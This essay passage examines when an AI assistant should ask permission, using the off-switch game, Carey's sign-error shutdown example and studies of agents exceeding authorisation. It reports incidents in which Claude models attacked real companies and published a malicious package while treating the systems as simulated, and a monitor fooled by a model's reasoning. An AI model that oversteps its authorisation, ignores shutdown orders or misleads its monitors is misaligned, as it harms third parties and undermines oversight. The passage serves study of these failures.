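benefit of waiting = the smaller of P(good) × average gain and P(bad) × average loss

For Maria's job, the expected benefit of waiting is 6 when the assistant is 80% sure and 0.6 when it is 98% sure. When a machine is very confident, this benefit is therefore so small that even a minor drawback to asking can outweigh it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work published after the original game as showing that the game's main results hold only if asking has no drawback.

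### When the person or the machine is mistaken

The proof also assumes that the person decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the only drawback of asking Maria is that she sometimes misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. An assistant that is 80% sure she wants the job should ask if it expects a wrong answer less than 43% of the time. If it is 98% sure, that threshold falls to 6%. Overconfidence therefore also makes an assistant too quick to dismiss a person as unreliable.

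Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P(override)

Here r is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(override) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. An overconfident machine's σ² is too small. The first term approaches zero as σ² does, and a machine that expects any human error will then prefer not to wait for the person's decision.

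Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a machine should sometimes disobey. If people occasionally give orders that go against their own preferences, a machine that infers those preferences from past orders can serve them better than one that always obeys. But it needs a good model of what people care about. In simulations, machines whose model left out some of those things disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

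For example, an assistant's model of Maria might cover pay and commuting time but not night shifts. If a job pays more and is closer to home, the model can't account for her turning it down, so the assistant will treat her refusal as a mistake. In the simulations, including irrelevant features did less harm than leaving out relevant ones. It made machines more obedient than necessary, but they still did better than machines that always obeyed.

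Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the machine follows every order and checks whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the machine keeps obeying. A trial of ten orders helped simulated machines whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

Some errors would survive such a trial. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The machine's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54. With the error, the machine calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The −50 outcome happens 5% of the time, which reduces the average value by 2.5, more than the machine can gain in the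 other cases.

A calibration test might miss this fault, because the machine correctly gives each possible preference a 50% chance but is wrong about what one of them implies. Carey shows that hard-coding the machine to obey shutdown orders makes the expected value positive again, at 0.9, provided the machine can't find a way around the button. Carey therefore favours a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

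The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents this as a debate over whether ignoring a fallible person's shutdown order is desirable or a flaw. The two sides are closer than that suggests, because Milli and colleagues also want machines to err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve. AI systems' overconfidence about people's preferences supports this advice, especially for orders to stop, since obeying one by mistake usually does little harm.

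A machine that acts without asking isn't always overconfident. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern, and only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

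If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to allow the code to run only on version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. It would rise to 2 if the assistant told the user which code it had and let the user decide. So asking permission is worth more when the assistant also shares what it knows.

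### Why a threshold tested on facts may fail

A developer might tell an assistant to ask whenever it is less than 97% sure that the user would approve. Factual questions are easy to grade, so the developer might use them to check whether the assistant is right 97% of the time when it is 97% confident. But the assistant could pass that test and still be right only 85% of the time when it is 97% sure of a user's approval. With the payoffs from Maria's job, acting would then be worth 4 and asking would be worth 7.5.

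That 85% is realistic. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a system called AutoPermissions that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. This is its accuracy across all predictions, so it may do better on its most confident ones.

Even a test on questions about minds might not be enough, because the decision model Jev's most confident answers were reliable on most sets of such questions but not all. Approval can also be harder to predict than a fact, however capable the model is. If people in Maria's situation would approve 80% of the time, given everything the assistant knows, a calibrated assistant would always ask because its confidence would never reach the threshold for acting without asking, while an overconfident assistant would reach the threshold and act.

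A developer needs many real approvals to test a high threshold. To be 95% confident that predictions above the threshold are wrong less than once in 30 times, the developer would need about 90 correct predictions in a row. The method that guarantees an AI judge's agreement with people also depends on human verdicts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise fixed thresholds because they ignore how bad a mistake would be. To act without asking, the assistant would need to be only 67% sure if wrongly accepting Maria's job meant a loss of 3 instead of 30, but 99.9% sure if the loss were 1,000.

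Tests of AI agents show that models can easily misjudge what a user has allowed. Some coding agents use a second model, a permission checker, to decide whether the user has authorised an action. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used agents and found that the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request.

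In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The checker let the agent delete another user's files, but blocked the same action once the request specified whose files to delete. The checker could apply the limit when the user stated it, but did not infer it. The study measured errors rather than confidence, so it can't show whether the checkers were overconfident.

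*OverAct* (2026) found that agents based on seven models often accessed more information than a request required, and did so much more often when the request was less specific. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when they faced malicious instructions planted to mislead them.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

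Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

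Claude Opus 4.7 showed the clearest sign of overconfidence about people. It found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway. Researchers later replayed parts of the transcript and asked the model what it was attacking. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part, a 27% chance that they had built the system for the exercise, and a 25% chance that the company was unrelated.

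The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission. It kept interacting with the company's system in about 69% of the replays. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made little difference (67%), but a notice on the system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model described the internet as simulated throughout. Separate copies of the model, which researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its steps.

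Overconfidence about what the operators had set up seems to explain part of this behaviour, but it can't explain all of it. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, researchers added stronger evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. If overconfidence had been the only problem, the model should have become more cautious. Anthropic describes the behaviour as reckless as well as biased.

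The incidents are weak evidence about calibration. Anthropic reports no probabilities from the original runs, and those from replays were unstable. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when asked why it was continuing. In another, Opus 4.7 gave a 95% probability that it had authorisation, but withdrew the claim when asked who had authorised it.

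The investigators also selected these cases because something had gone wrong. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. A model that is 99.9% sure it is in a closed exercise should be wrong about once in every 1,000 runs, so a few failures among many runs don't rule out good calibration. To measure calibration, researchers would also need the model's probabilities from the runs where it was right.

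Opus 4.7's answers suggest that calibration may not have been its main problem. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company is a strong reason to stop. Even with the milder payoffs from Maria's job, acting with 75% confidence is worth 0, while asking is worth 6.5. But in its reasoning, the model raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the replays, and a well-calibrated probability can't help if the model never works it out before acting.

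Giving models an easy way to stop may also help. Another model in the incidents, an internal research model, began attacking outside systems after its target went offline. In replays, researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

### Do overseers know when to trust a model?

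A model's explanation can mislead whoever is checking its work. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw them without the reasoning, but only about 1% when it could also read Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated.

People can also trust explanations too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed models' answers to factual questions to 301 people and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants could read the model's explanation but not see its internal confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities. The table shows how well participants' confidence and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were in the model's usual style (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

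| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

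The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with wording that was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of models always expressing their real confidence, they kept only the responses in which the wording matched the token probability. For those responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

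The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. An overseer who only has to decide whether to block an action might benefit more, because recognising a doubtful proposal could be enough.

These results come from factual questions and older models, so they may not carry over to decisions about what someone wants. Maria might rely on an assistant's summary of the contract, but she knows better than any assistant whether she wants the job. Wording that matches a model's confidence also passes on any error in that confidence. If an assistant is 95% sure of claims that are true 75% of the time, it misleads Maria when it says it is sure, even though it is reporting its confidence accurately.

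### The cost of asking too often

For a single important decision, asking is usually safer. An unnecessary question about Maria's job does at most 1 unit of harm, while accepting a job she doesn't want does 30. But an agent may take thousands of small steps. Suppose it takes 1,000, each with a 99.9% chance of approval, and a mistake still does 30 units of harm. Asking every time would do up to 1,000 units of harm and prevent one mistake on average.

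Too many questions could also make the answers less useful. Suppose Maria is so tired of requests that she stops reading them, approving 90% and rejecting the rest. If 80% of the proposals are good, asking is now worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, less than the 2 from acting without asking.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines that were more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but were less useful to people, especially when they had many possible actions. Machines were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, which supports improving calibration instead of simply making machines more uncertain.

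Developers face a similar trade-off in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one its employees found much more usable. Training for that version penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate obstacles. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. It doesn't say whether the penalty for asking questions also contributed.

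Settling permissions in advance can reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* proposes that a model draft permissions for the task and that the user edit and approve them. The user may still need to repeat important limits. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

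Software can also screen actions and involve the user only when necessary. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and prompts the user for instructions after three blocks in a row. Anthropic tested this mode on transcripts from three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise.
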